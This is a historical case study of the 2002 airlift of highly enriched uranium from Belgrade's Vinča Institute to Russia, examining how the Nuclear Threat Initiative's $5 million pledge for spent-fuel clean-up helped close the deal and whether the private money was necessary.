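# The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the 2002 removal of uranium from Vinča: a precedent for philanthropy on catastrophic risk

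## The uranium at Vinča and why it stayed there until 2002

On 22 August 2002 a Russian aircraft flew 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a nuclear weapon, from Belgrade to Russia. The uranium had been stored for more than two decades at the Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, a research centre just outside the Yugoslav capital. Governments paid for the removal, but Yugoslavia also wanted help with the institute's used fuel and closed reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, pledged up to $5 million for that work. In a statement the next day, Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired the foundation, called the project "a model for action" (NTI, 2002). Funders still cite it as a case in which a modest private contribution helped to remove a very large danger.

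### The fuel and the institute

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) and is not usable in a weapon. Uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the Vinča fuel was enriched to 80%. Obtaining such material is the hardest part of making a bomb, as the nonproliferation specialist Matthew Bunn wrote in *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen*, published in the Los Angeles Times a week after the flight. Blending HEU down into LEU makes it unusable in a weapon.

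Vinča, a civilian institute, had highly enriched uranium (HEU) because many research reactors run on it. The two superpowers and a handful of smaller suppliers shipped such reactors worldwide during the 1950s and 1960s. More than 130 operating research reactors in over 40 countries still used HEU when Philipp Bleek, then a graduate student at Harvard, wrote *Project Vinca* (2003), the fullest account of the removal. He interviewed most of the main participants, many of them anonymously, and NTI helped fund his research.

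Yugoslavia founded the institute in 1948 as its first nuclear research centre. Its scientists built a small reactor there, RB, in 1958, and a much larger one, RA, followed in 1959 with Soviet help. Both first ran on unenriched or low-enriched fuel and switched to Soviet-supplied 80% HEU in 1976. The institute stopped running RA in 1984 because of safety concerns. RB kept operating, but most of the HEU no longer had a use. A State Department official told UPI (2002) that the institute no longer needed it, although its director in the 1990s still hoped to restart RA.

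Bleek gives this inventory of the fuel before the removal:

| Material | Pieces | Uranium | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh HEU fuel | 5,046 | 48.4 kg | RA reactor storage areas |
| Spent HEU fuel | 480 | 4.6 kg | Inside the RA reactor |
| Spent HEU fuel | 884 | 8.5 kg | RA spent-fuel pool |
| Spent LEU fuel | 6,656 | 2,430 kg | RA spent-fuel pool |

Other counts differ slightly. Koch (1997), in *Yugoslavia's Nuclear Legacy*, gave 5,056 fresh pieces holding 48.2 kg. Russia's atomic energy ministry, in a notice on the STAR Site, counted 5,046 pieces with a gross weight of 817 kg. Most of the difference in weight is aluminium, which made up the bulk of every piece.

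Fresh fuel is easier to steal than spent fuel because it has never been in a running reactor and is barely radioactive. People can handle and move it without heavy shielding, and it is hard to detect. Spent fuel normally gives off enough radiation to disable and eventually kill an unprotected thief, but whether Vinča's still did was disputed. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear material, told Bleek that the spent fuel had lost too much radioactivity to deter a thief. The institute's director, Krunoslav Subotić, called it "certainly highly radioactive", though nobody had measured it recently. Either way, it lay in barrels six or seven metres under water, and lifting them out would have taken a large crane.

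The spent fuel was the worse problem for people living nearby. Its barrels had been corroding for years, gas was building up inside some of them, and Koch reported that the radioactivity of the pool water had doubled since 1995. Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002) reprinted a passage in which Bunn wrote that dead rats floated in the pool. American officials worried about the fresh fuel, while Yugoslav scientists worried about the spent fuel, and this difference led to the eventual bargain.

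### How many bombs, and how great a danger

NTI put the fresh fuel at "two and a half nuclear bombs worth". The State Department said it was enough for two, and Bleek calls it barely enough for one. These figures are compatible because a sophisticated weapon needs much less uranium than a crude one, and the American estimate assumed a sophisticated design. Albright (1999), in *What about Yugoslavia's Nuclear Explosive Material?*, had already made this distinction, counting two weapons of the more advanced type or one of the simpler type, though his total included about 10 kg of lightly used HEU. Press reports sometimes confused the two estimates. In 2000 The Independent wrote of enough material for "several crude nuclear weapons", pairing the higher number with the simpler design.

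Most of the American officials Bleek interviewed said they worried mainly about terrorists, who would most likely have attempted the crude device and would have needed almost the whole stock to build it. "Two and a half bombs" is what a technically capable state could have made from the same uranium.

Experts judged that any group able to build a bomb could also recover the uranium from the fuel, so the fuel's form offered no real protection. Security depended on guards and fences, and accounts of these vary. The Belgrade journalist Anastasijevic (1997) reported in *Belgrade is a Uranium Keg* that IAEA experts had objected to security consisting of a single police officer and barbed wire. Koch, writing the same year, described armed guards at the entrance to the store, unarmed guards inside the fence, new IAEA cameras and monthly inspections. Koch also found that American and IAEA officials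 were satisfied for the moment. The IAEA later helped to install a steel storage cage. Visitors still noticed no radiation detectors, although Subotić maintained that "some kind of sensors" were in place.

The staff were also a security risk. An IAEA official told Bleek that in the mid to late 1990s, the director let underpaid employees clock in and then leave for second jobs to feed their families. Such employees might have considered an offer for the uranium. Hardly anyone used the fresh fuel after 1984, so a theft might also have gone unnoticed for some time.

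The fuel's bulk would have made it hard to steal, however. A thief who wanted enough uranium for a bomb would have had to take thousands of pieces weighing hundreds of kilograms in total. Subotić thought only "brute force" could do it. An armed group could probably have overcome the few guards, but police and soldiers were close by in Belgrade. Several American officials thought the press accounts were sensational. One of them, who had seen intelligence reports of Iranian interest in the site and remained sceptical, told Bleek that people exaggerated the danger for political purposes, though ones "we all agree with". He still favoured moving the uranium, and every American official Bleek interviewed accepted that Vinča posed some proliferation threat.

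The Yugoslav government could have taken the fuel far more easily than any gang, since it commanded the guards and would have had up to a month between inspections. Potter, Miljanic and Slaus (2000), in *Tito's Nuclear Legacy*, considered this the most plausible danger. They reported that Yugoslavia had twice run a nuclear weapons programme, first from the late 1940s to the early 1960s and again from 1974 to 1987. Koch had earlier found too little public evidence to call the work a serious weapons programme, but the later article rests on better evidence, because Slaus attended the secret meeting that revived the effort in 1974 and Miljanic worked on it in the 1980s. The programme had concentrated on plutonium rather than uranium, however, and by their own account it never got far. Most of the officials Albright consulted in 1999 expected no diversion and thought that Yugoslavia would struggle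 to produce a weapon. Albright added that President Slobodan Milošević had little reason to alienate Russia, his most important friend. Albright was more worried about theft, or a sale by senior officials if the regime collapsed.

Inspections lapsed during the Kosovo war. IAEA inspectors visited Vinča in late January 1999 but could not get visas in February or March. In April the British defence secretary, George Robertson, said in answer to a parliamentary question that IAEA inspectors monitored any nuclear material at the site (Hansard, *Vinca Institute*), but they were unable to do so at the time. They did not return until 3 June, after more than two months of NATO bombing, when the uranium was still there.

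A successful theft was therefore unlikely in any given year. The case for removing the uranium still held, because the institute had little use for it, losing it could have caused immense harm, and one flight would end the risk.

### Why nobody removed it in the 1990s

American officials had known of the uranium since late 1994 or early 1995, and they knew how to carry out such a removal. The United States took almost 600 kg of HEU out of Kazakhstan in 1994, in Project Sapphire, and arranged for Britain to accept HEU from Georgia in 1998, in Operation Auburn Endeavor. But both operations left officials reluctant to repeat them. Rose Gottemoeller, who ran nonproliferation work at the US Department of Energy in the later Clinton years, told Bleek that bringing the Kazakh material to America had been a "heavy lift", and that Auburn Endeavor had set US agencies against each other and caused political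 trouble for the British prime minister, Tony Blair. Her colleagues felt they could not ask for the same thing again.

Russia, as the original supplier, was the obvious alternative, but accounts of its position conflict. WISE (1997), an anti-nuclear group that summarised trade-press reports, wrote that the Russian atomic energy ministry refused to take the fuel back. Koch thought the ministry might change its mind if it were paid. Gottemoeller said that her side had tried "fairly vigorously" and that the Russians cited the lack of a law allowing them to accept the material. Potter and colleagues gave the opposite account in 2000, writing that the ministry had repeatedly said it was ready to take the fuel and that American agencies were causing the delay by arguing over how much to pay and which of them should pay it. Neither side was disinterested, since Gottemoeller had been responsible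 for the effort and William Potter had spent years lobbying her and other officials to act. Russia's position may also have softened between 1997 and 2000. Leaving aside the legal objection, the accounts agree that nobody had settled the price.

Milošević's government was also an obstacle. According to trade-press reports in early 1997, Vinča officials were asking foreigners to take the fresh fuel away before it fell into criminal hands. The institute's director at the time, Miroslav Kopečni, denied this to Anastasijevic and insisted that Yugoslavia had bought the uranium and owned it. His denial deserves some caution because, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Yugoslavia Nuclear Chronology* (2008), Milošević reportedly intimidated officials who voiced concern about the material and replaced Kopečni for speaking out. Koch also quotes Kopečni as willing to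 return the HEU to Russia in exchange for a corresponding quantity of LEU.

Foreign governments would not deal with Belgrade. The United States and the United Nations did not recognise Milošević's government, which blocked most aid, even for safety. Estimates from 1997 put the cost of repacking the spent fuel and cleaning the pool at around $300,000. The IAEA got round the ban in part by declaring a nuclear emergency, which gave it access to special funds, but the Yugoslav government was supposed to provide the rest and had not done so. American diplomats also stayed away because, as one of them told Bleek, the last thing anyone wanted was to give Milošević a bargaining chip.

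The war ended what chance there had been of removing the uranium. Potter urged the Clinton administration to add the uranium to the talks that ended the NATO campaign in 1999. A senior official left a message with Potter's assistant saying, in effect, that anyone who expected this "must be smoking something strong".

A more ambitious plan also delayed action on Vinča. In 1999 the United States, Russia and the IAEA opened talks, called the Tripartite Initiative, on returning the HEU from all Soviet-supplied research reactors to Russia. Potter argued that the State Department had been unwilling to deal with single sites until Russia agreed to the whole plan. One agreement could cover many reactors and spare officials a separate negotiation for each. But the talks stalled over cost, among other things, and the three parties had different aims. An IAEA official said the United States was motivated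 by nonproliferation, the agency by safety and Russia by money. Vinča, among the most exposed sites on the list, had to wait for terms that suited all the others. When American experts visited the institute soon after the talks began, Yugoslav officials also refused to discuss the fresh fuel separately from the spent fuel.

Milošević conceded the election in October 2000. State Department officials saw at once that a new government in Belgrade might be willing to talk about Vinča.

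### A foundation that meant to act

NTI began in the same months. According to its publication *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, Turner, the founder of CNN, telephoned Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy secretary of energy, after watching a television report on the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed a decade after the Cold War. Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar had championed the American programme that secured weapons and nuclear material in the former Soviet Union after 1991. Nunn and Curtis spent six months from July 2000 studying whether a private body could do anything useful in a field that belongs mainly to governments.

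Turner and Nunn announced the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington on 8 January 2001, with Turner promising $250 million over five years. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) reports Nunn as saying that $50 million a year was "small potatoes" compared with the problem, so the foundation would look for niches and try to be a catalyst. Curtis, its first president, described the role to Bleek as "advocacy plus action". NTI would press governments to do more, as many research and campaign groups did, but it would also pay for projects and help carry them out. It generally would not take over work that was inherently a government's job.

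Vinča suited that plan unusually well. Laura Holgate, the NTI vice president who later handled the project, told Bleek that the founding study had named the institute as a candidate. The threat there was clear, no government was dealing with it, and the site was small enough for a private organisation to consider taking on.

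## How NTI's pledge helped close the deal

A gap-filling grant is private money for one item that a public project needs but public bodies cannot or will not fund in time. At Vinča, the public project was the removal of the fresh fuel. Yugoslavia demanded work on the spent fuel and the closed reactor in return, and NTI pledged $5 million for that work, with none of it for the flight.

Published accounts often misstate what NTI's money paid for. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the removal would cost $3 million and that NTI would cover most of it. The IAEA managed NTI's money but made a similar mistake eight years later in *Massive Operation Safely Secures Serbian Nuclear Fuel in Russia*, which says that American officials and NTI agreed to fund the removal of the fresh fuel. The accounts from 2002 that were better informed match each other. Kerr (2002) wrote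 in *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* that the $5 million was for decommissioning the reactor and managing 2.4 tons of spent fuel, and American officials gave the same explanation in VOA's *US Confirms Transfer of Weapons-Grade Uranium* (2002). A separate IAEA list of contributions also records $4.9 million from NTI for repackaging the corroded spent fuel and shipping it out.

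### A request with a week to answer

NTI first considered dealing with Vinča by itself. Laura Holgate had a preliminary conversation with a commercial firm about visiting the institute to find out what the material was and whether a legitimate business deal was possible under IAEA safeguards. She mentioned this to government officials. Debra Cagan of the State Department soon phoned and told her to "stay the hell away from Vinca" because the department had a plan, and NTI dropped the idea.

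Cagan ran an office in the department's European bureau that handled military and nonproliferation problems. She had begun planning the removal in the spring of 2001, around the time Serbian police arrested Milošević. The State Department officials whom Bleek interviewed all said the main reason for the timing was that Belgrade had a friendly government and nobody knew how long that would last.

Two of her decisions sped up the project but made enemies. She took Vinča out of the stalled Tripartite Initiative, so it no longer had to wait for a general agreement with Russia. She also kept the US Energy Department largely out of the planning, although its experts had worked on the site for years. Outside specialists told Bleek that Energy Department and IAEA officials resented this. The Energy Department officials concerned declined to speak to him.

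Cagan sought money from the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund (NDF), a State Department fund for urgent nonproliferation work. The NDF has "notwithstanding authority", a legal power to spend money regardless of other laws. This was useful because Yugoslavia was still under American sanctions. The fund's review panel approved the project in June 2001.

The NDF's approval covered the fresh fuel, but American experts had known since their 1999 visit that Belgrade wanted the spent fuel dealt with too. In July 2001 Cagan rang Holgate again, this time to ask for $5 million. Yugoslavia had just handed Milošević to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, and a senior Yugoslav official was about to visit Washington. Cagan wanted to offer him a package of benefits centred on Vinča, and she needed NTI's commitment within a week.

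State Department officials described the $5 million as Cagan's judgment of "what it would take" to get Yugoslavia to agree. It was not based on an estimate of the work. An IAEA official told Bleek that the money could not solve the spent fuel problem or pay for the decommissioning, and probably would not even cover managing the waste. But it was enough to make a serious start, which was what Cagan needed to offer.

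Holgate asked for "a robust answer to why the government can't do this itself". Cagan replied that the spent fuel did not pose a weapons threat, and that every American aid programme that might have helped was restricted to materials, people and facilities that could produce weapons. Holgate later gave RFE/RL (2002) a similar explanation, saying Congress typically prohibits spending nonproliferation money on anything that looks environmental. Other State Department officials disputed this after the operation, but in July 2001 NTI had only Cagan's account and accepted it.

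NTI's executive committee of Turner, Nunn and Curtis then met by telephone. According to NTI staff, Turner's first question was also why the government could not pay. Nunn explained, and Turner agreed to the grant. Holgate told RFE/RL that the decision took five days and that this was NTI's biggest single grant. In 2010 Nunn told the IAEA that NTI had committed the money "within 24 hours". Holgate's version is more reliable because she took the request herself and was speaking only a year later, though Nunn may have meant only the committee's part in the decision.

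### The offer that Washington stopped mentioning

The State Department presented the package almost at once. In early August 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell raised Vinča with Miroljub Labus, the Yugoslav deputy prime minister. Later that day Elizabeth Jones, the assistant secretary for Europe, described the package to Labus, including the possibility of NTI money. The Yugoslav and Serbian governments gave a mixed response.

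After the attacks of 11 September, Cagan's office turned to preparations for the war in Afghanistan, and the project stalled for several months. In that time Nunn telephoned Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, twice and argued that the attacks had made the uranium at Vinča a more urgent matter. Armitage was the right person to call because he had backed Cagan early on and had approved NTI's involvement over the objections of the department's arms control and nonproliferation side, under John Bolton. In the autumn Armitage briefed Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and won her support. Bleek thinks outside pressure, including Nunn's calls, was important in keeping Vinča on the department's agenda, though no official he quotes says that the calls restarted the work.

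Formal negotiations began in February 2002. Raymond Smith, a negotiator for the NDF, and Allan Krass, a nuclear specialist at the State Department, met the Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet, in Belgrade and offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel. This was roughly the market value of the uranium in it, although extracting the uranium from the aluminium would cost more than the uranium would fetch. American officials disliked paying even that much, because they did not want other countries to conclude that such material had a price. One of them told Bleek that it was the most they could justify "without risking charges of bribery or payoffs", and the final contract described the money as payment for packaging and removal.

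Domazet called the HEU a strategic and valuable resource and told the Americans that he could only take a package proposal to his superiors. Smith and Krass had instructions not to negotiate a package, and they left after two days without a deal.

The American team had known about NTI's money since the board approved it, but, as one official told Bleek, they were "under strict instruction not to discuss it with the Serbs", because parts of the State Department still hoped to keep NTI out. The Yugoslav side had heard about the money from Jones six months earlier and was waiting for it. The department was therefore partly responsible for the deadlock, because Domazet was holding out for money that one part of the department had already put forward and another part had told its negotiators to leave out.

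Holgate was in Moscow on other business when the American embassy in Belgrade asked her to explain NTI's role to Domazet by telephone. She thought the subject too sensitive for a phone call and offered to stop in Belgrade on her way home. A few days after Smith and Krass had left, she and William Severe, who managed the project day to day for Cagan, met Domazet, and she pledged NTI's support. They came away with what she called "agreement in principle". The contrast between the two meetings also helped Cagan's side in Washington. One State Department official told Bleek that it enabled them to get Armitage's backing "to keep Bolton out of the picture".

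### Parallel papers

After the agreement in principle, Yugoslavia still stood to lose its leverage once the aircraft took off, while the work on the spent fuel would go on for years. Domazet therefore wanted a document that explicitly tied the uranium's removal to that work. The State Department refused because a linked contract would have made NTI a party to a decision on moving HEU. Its officials felt that such decisions "don't belong in the hands of a private organization", as one of them put it.

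The two sides settled on parallel sets of agreements with Yugoslavia. The United States negotiated one set about the fresh fuel, and NTI negotiated the other about the spent fuel. Holgate told Bleek that the deal's supporters in Belgrade had to win over sceptics and opponents, so for every new decision they wanted an American paper about removing the valuable material and an NTI paper about what Yugoslavia would get in return. This was not always possible, and Domazet eventually accepted agreements that matched only roughly. The arrangement kept NTI out of the American contract, but every stage required talks among several parties. It also gave Yugoslavia less protection than Domazet had wanted, because the two sets of agreements were linked only informally.

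NTI also had to decide who would spend its money. It had no expertise in managing corroded reactor fuel, and Holgate said that the more her colleagues looked into the work, the more complex it seemed and the more they worried about legal liability. They considered hiring private firms, and they offered the money to the State Department, which declined it. They then turned to the IAEA, which employed nuclear safety experts, was used to awarding contracts and already had a liability agreement. Curtis added that the agency would account for how it spent the money. In its press release, NTI also cited the agency's decade of work with the institute.

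This would have been impossible a few years earlier, because the IAEA did not accept money from private organisations out of concern that donors would gain undue influence over it. But by 2002 NTI had already set a precedent with a grant for the agency's work on the physical security of nuclear sites.

Domazet objected to the choice. In his experience, UN agency officials came to Belgrade, rented the best houses and drove expensive white cars while buildings kept crumbling. Holgate thought he was confusing the IAEA with the UN's development programme. The institute's scientists, who had worked with the IAEA for years, helped change Domazet's mind. The agency also promised to employ institute staff and buy materials locally where it could, and then added about $2 million of its own. One of its officials later admitted that it had only partly kept its promise on hiring and purchasing.

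### Moscow's price and the last night in Belgrade

Russia cooperated more readily than expected, given its record in the 1990s. Cagan had known Mikhail Ryzhov, a senior official at the Russian atomic energy ministry, since they worked on another uranium agreement in the early 1990s, and Ryzhov favoured the removal. Russia was also being paid, and American officials offered Bleek several guesses about its other motives. Some thought it wanted to cooperate after 11 September or was truly concerned about the fuel. Others thought it wanted to establish that such shipments were legitimate, because it hoped to earn money by importing spent fuel from foreign power reactors.

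Smith went to Moscow in May and June 2002 to agree prices with two Russian institutes, one for transporting the uranium and the other for processing it. Tom Wander, who ran an Energy Department programme that already paid for blending down Russian HEU, had happened to learn of the project in April and offered to include the Vinča material. This saved the American side money, because the Russians had been asking for much more than his programme's usual rate. The processing institute, at Dimitrovgrad, was one of the two sites where the programme operated, so it already had American oversight and some improved security.

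The State Department, the American embassy, the IAEA, NTI and the Russian transport institute attended the final talks in Belgrade in July. The Americans wanted the uranium out the following month. An IAEA official described the negotiations to Bleek as "fairly aggressive and fairly confrontational", with the implication that other American aid would not arrive if the shipment was late. The Americans pressed Domazet to telephone his prime minister on the spot, which he did reluctantly.

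He still hesitated, so Bertram Braun, an official at the embassy, added two concessions. The United States would organise an international donors' conference to help pay for the rest of the clean-up, which everyone expected to cost far more than NTI and the IAEA had pledged. The embassy would also help Vinča scientists visit the United States, since the deal would permanently end their reactor research. The parties finished the agreement on the evening of 15 July at a restaurant where they had planned to celebrate, editing the final draft on the owner's computer.

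NTI's pledge got the negotiations moving in February, but it did not close the deal alone. By July the Yugoslavs were also weighing the payment for the fuel, the IAEA's contribution, the promise of more donors and a thinly veiled threat to their aid. Over the next two weeks the Serbian and Yugoslav governments formally approved the shipment and the permanent closure of the RA reactor, according to *Shipment of Vinča Institute's HEU Fresh Fuel to Russia*, an account by Pešić and Šotić, two of the institute's scientists.

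### Who paid for what

Bleek's figures make it possible to separate the cost of the removal from the cost of the work that Yugoslavia demanded in return:

| Item | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Yugoslavia for the fresh fuel, including $20,000 for transport | State Department | $720,000 |
| Hire of containers and the flight | State Department | $467,000 |
| Separating the uranium from the aluminium | State Department | $912,000 |
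| Blending down to LEU | Energy Department | about $400,000 |
| **Removal, total** | | **about $2.5 million** |
| Spent fuel, reactor and waste storage | NTI | up to $5 million |
| Spent fuel, reactor and waste storage | IAEA | about $2 million |

The State Department's three items come to $2.1 million, which fits its public statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, that about $2 million came from the NDF. The same statement put total American funding at "nearly $3 million", several hundred thousand dollars more than the items' total. Staff costs may account for some of the difference. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Abraham Commends International Cooperation in Successful Mission to Remove Belgrade Uranium* (2002) gives the Energy Department's spending as about $400,000 and mentions its experts and personnel separately.

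The pledges for the other work came to almost three times the itemised cost of the removal. Most of the money in the deal was therefore for the problem that worried the Yugoslavs, and the largest share of that money was private. Reporters who saw a $3 million operation and a $5 million donation in the same announcement could easily assume that the donation had paid for the operation.

### The operation in August

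The institute's staff had been preparing since July. American and Russian experts had inspected the old Soviet containers in the spring and found that they did not meet modern standards, so the fuel had to travel in new ones. Before the new containers arrived, the staff removed the paper and plastic wrapping from about 4,000 of the pieces, because only bare pieces would fit.

The new containers arrived by air on 14 August, and packing began the next day in the RA reactor hall. According to Pešić and Šotić, the staff taped the pieces into small bundles, threaded the bundles on nylon string and slid them into aluminium tubes. Two IAEA inspectors measured about 1% of the pieces and found nothing wrong. Everyone left through a single metal detector. Bleek and Kerr both say the packing took two days, but Pešić and Šotić describe three, which would mean it ended on 17 August, the day Serbian customs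 officers came to seal the containers.

By then the secret was partly out. Two Vinča scientists who opposed the removal had been writing to Belgrade newspapers since July, arguing that the country was giving up its last valuable asset in advanced nuclear technology. Someone at the institute had also told a local paper about the preparations. The scientists' protests might have raised enough opposition to stop the shipment, but most of the country was on holiday in August.

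On the afternoon of 21 August the staff loaded the containers onto a lorry. They waited under guard for about twelve hours, with orders not to contact anyone. After midnight the police closed the whole route to the airport, a distance of 33 kilometres (Bos 2002, *Yugoslavia / Uranium*). About 1,200 armed police and troops took part, with helicopters overhead and snipers on rooftops. Three convoys, two of them decoys, set out by different roads. An IAEA official complained to Bleek that the security was excessive, raised the cost and set a bad precedent for later removals. Holgate defended it because the leak had removed the advantage of surprise and because some of those involved knew about the black market in Yugoslavia.

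The aircraft took off at 08:05 on 22 August and landed about four hours later at Ulyanovsk. Lorries carried the fuel the remaining hundred kilometres or so to Dimitrovgrad, where Russian and American specialists were to verify it before the institute blended it down.

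## Whether the private money was necessary, and what followed from it

NTI's grant could have mattered in two ways. Its counterfactual impact depends on whether the uranium would have stayed in Belgrade without it, and for how long. Its catalytic effect is any later public action or spending that it helped bring about, such as removals from other countries. A grant can have either effect without the other. If Washington would have found $5 million elsewhere, NTI made no difference to the uranium at Vinča, but the episode could still have pushed Congress to act on other sites.

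### The case that the deal needed NTI

Belgrade had refused since 1999 to deal with the fresh fuel separately. Talks in February 2002 failed, and resumed only after NTI joined them. In NTI's press release, Nunn said he believed that without the foundation "the project would not have gone forward". According to the same release, Armitage told NTI that its efforts were "critical to and a major factor in" closing the deal. In a public statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, the State Department called NTI's funds "essential to the successful transfer".

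The Energy Department gave NTI less credit. Its press release, reposted as *Abraham Hails Cooperation in Removing Uranium from Belgrade* (2002), credited NTI with "an important supporting role" and the department's own experts with a "pivotal" one. Neither department was neutral, since the State Department had asked for NTI's money and kept Energy largely out of the planning.

All this shows that Yugoslavia wanted help with the spent fuel badly enough to hold out for it, but not that the help had to come from a foundation. The negotiators who failed in February had orders not to offer a package of any kind, and Domazet would probably have accepted $5 million of public money just as readily. NTI's counterfactual impact therefore depends on why Washington did not offer that money.

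### Whether Washington could have paid

The day after the flight, the State Department said in a fact sheet that the government "lacks the authority to fund this critical element" of the project. NTI said the same in its own release, and Kerr, reporting at the time, attributed the claim to NTI. Cagan had told Holgate that a legal analysis supported it, but other officials involved did not recall one when Bleek asked them.

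The NDF's notwithstanding authority casts doubt on this explanation. The Government Accountability Office's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund* (2012) found that the fund had used this authority for projects in North Korea, where sanctions prohibited American assistance. A State Department official who raised the point with Bleek questioned only whether a clean-up would have been an appropriate use of the fund and whether the department's leaders and Congress would have supported it.

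Money was also short. The fund had about $15 million a year, according to *Global Cleanout* (Bleek, 2004), a follow-up study of five uranium removals. It was already spending $2.1 million on Vinča, and another $5 million would have brought the total to almost half its annual budget. Officials also had good reason to worry about Congress. In 2004 the audit office found the fund's activities legal but apparently "inconsistent with expectations about the scope of the program's mission", according to Kohlmeier's *GAO Report Discloses Problems With State Department Nonproliferation Program*. The auditors objected to long-term projects in a fund meant for emergencies, and a clean-up lasting many years would have invited the same complaint.

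Other officials gave Bleek simpler reasons. One said the department did not want people to think the United States was taking on the spent fuel problem. Another said the government could "absolutely" have done the work itself, but probably not in the time available.

In the autumn of 2002, congressional staff looked into whether the private money had been necessary, because some in Congress disliked the idea that the government had needed a private organisation to deal with a nuclear threat. Senior officials from the State and Energy departments assured the staff that their departments had all the authority and money they needed. Holgate, who was present, told Bleek that she was "absolutely flabbergasted" to hear this. The officials had an obvious motive for giving that assurance, since the alternative was to admit that their departments could not do the job.

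How much credit NTI deserves depends on which of these explanations is right. If the government could not legally pay, the uranium would have stayed at Vinča until another donor appeared or Congress changed the law, which it did in October 2004. NTI would then deserve most of the credit for removing the obstacle.

If the government could have paid but would not, how much credit NTI deserves depends on what officials would have done if Holgate had refused. Armitage and Rice both supported the removal and might have ordered someone to find the money. The government also had other things to offer. In Project Sapphire it gave Kazakhstan more than $20 million of aid in kind on top of a cash payment, although an official told Bleek that the United States had intended to fund much of this anyway. Bunn suggested that the Energy Department could offer an institute's scientists $5 million of joint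 research over five years in exchange for their HEU. If officials would have done something like this, NTI mainly saved the government money and trouble.

If the government could have paid for the removal, but only later, then NTI's money made it happen sooner. In that case, its impact was to avoid whatever risk the uranium would have posed during the delay.

The legal explanation is the weakest of these, because the NDF's powers were so broad and officials who worked on the project did not believe it. Cagan may well have been right about the other aid programmes. Most likely, officials could have found the money, but only through a slow and uncertain fight inside the government, which NTI spared them. Without NTI, Vinča would probably have had to wait for the wider programme of returns to Russia, which made its first shipment in September 2003. Even then it might not have been among the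 first sites cleared, because Belgrade was asking for a lot and an Energy Department official described the strategy at that stage as "picking the ripe fruit". A delay of one to several years seems more plausible than permanent failure. The State Department was anxious to act while Belgrade had a friendly government. Although nobody could have counted on it in 2001, no hostile government followed, and Belgrade went on cooperating over the spent fuel for the rest of the decade.

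Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from Bleek's research, which NTI supported. Holgate was his source for both Cagan's request and the meeting with congressional staff. Bleek also had his own interest in the policy, since in May 2003 he had drafted ideas for Senator Lugar on legislation to remove nuclear material. But he printed the testimony most damaging to NTI's account, including the official's "absolutely", and his research is more reliable on this question than any of the press releases.

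### A break-even sum

A short calculation shows how much risk the removal had to eliminate to justify NTI's $5 million. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of the danger at Vinča.

Suppose that a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion. Five million dollars is five millionths of that, so the grant breaks even if it cuts the probability of an attack by 5 in a million. Now suppose there was a 50% chance that the deal would have happened without NTI. The grant then gets credit for only half of the expected benefit, and the removal must cut the probability by 10 in a million. In general:

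required cut in probability = cost of grant ÷ (cost of attack × chance that the deal depended on the grant)

If the deal had a 90% chance of happening anyway, the removal would have had to cut the risk by 50 in a million. If NTI only brought the removal forward by, say, two years, the uranium would have had to pose a risk of 2.5 in a million in each of those years.

Someone who thought a theft very unlikely could still accept these numbers. A 1 in 1,000 chance of theft each year, and a 1 in 50 chance that the thieves would then explode a bomb, give an annual risk of an explosion of 20 in a million. But nobody has measured either probability. If both guesses are ten times too high, the annual risk falls to 0.2 in a million and the grant fails the test.

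The calculation also leaves out several considerations, most of which count against the grant. Terrorists who found nothing at Vinča might have tried another reactor, so preventing a theft there would not necessarily have prevented an attack. The uranium could still have been stolen in Russia until the institute at Dimitrovgrad blended it down. Governments and the IAEA committed about $4.5 million of their own to the deal, which they could have used elsewhere. Other countries might have raised their price after seeing what Belgrade got. NTI could have spent its $5 million on something better, so breaking even is a low standard. In the grant's favor, the calculation gives no value to making leaking fuel safe, which is the work the grant actually paid for.

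### What became of the promises

That work began slowly. By late summer 2003 the IAEA had spent about $500,000 of its own and NTI's money, according to Bleek. This paid for dosimeters, protective clothing, equipment for analysing samples from the pool, and an inventory of unidentified material in the water.

The Americans were in less of a hurry once the fresh fuel had gone. They told Belgrade that its spent fuel was not necessarily a high priority, because only a small part of it was HEU and the United States wanted to collect spent HEU from other countries first. One official suggested the Serbs try European governments. "We promised not to run off on them," a State Department official told Bleek. "I guess that's the only real promise." In September 2004 Bleek wrote that the donors' conference now looked unlikely to take place.

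A donors' conference eventually met in Vienna on 21 September 2006, with the IAEA leading the fundraising. More than a dozen countries took part, according to the IAEA's *Vinca's Long & Winding Road Nears Milestone*, and the US Energy Department and NTI had provided the initial money. The agency had just agreed a $4.3 million contract with Serbia and a Russian consortium to prepare about 8,000 pieces of fuel for shipping. Workers would have to use remote-controlled tools because the fuel was leaking. The Government of Serbia reported that its science minister hoped all the fuel would be in Russia by 2008. In April 2008 the project was still $25 million short, even after the European Commission had agreed to contribute $8.63 million (Scoop, *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*, 2008).

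Serbia and Russia later signed a $25 million contract for the removal. NS Energy, a trade publication, listed the contributors to the contract and to the separate work of repackaging and shipping the fuel:

| Contributor | $25 million contract | Repackaging and shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | $11.0 million | – |
| European Community | – | $11.1 million |
| United States | $7.0 million | – |
| NTI | $0.1 million | $4.9 million |
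| Russia | $3.0 million | – |
| IAEA | $2.9 million | – |
| Czech Republic | $1.0 million | – |
| **Total** | **$25.0 million** | **$16.0 million** |

NTI's two contributions add up to $5 million, which is its full pledge and about an eighth of the $41 million total. These figures are contributions, not audited spending, but they suggest that NTI paid in full. Serbia paid more than twice as much as NTI for a clean-up that it had demanded in exchange for its uranium. The United States, which had said in 2002 that it had no authority to fund such work, gave $7 million.

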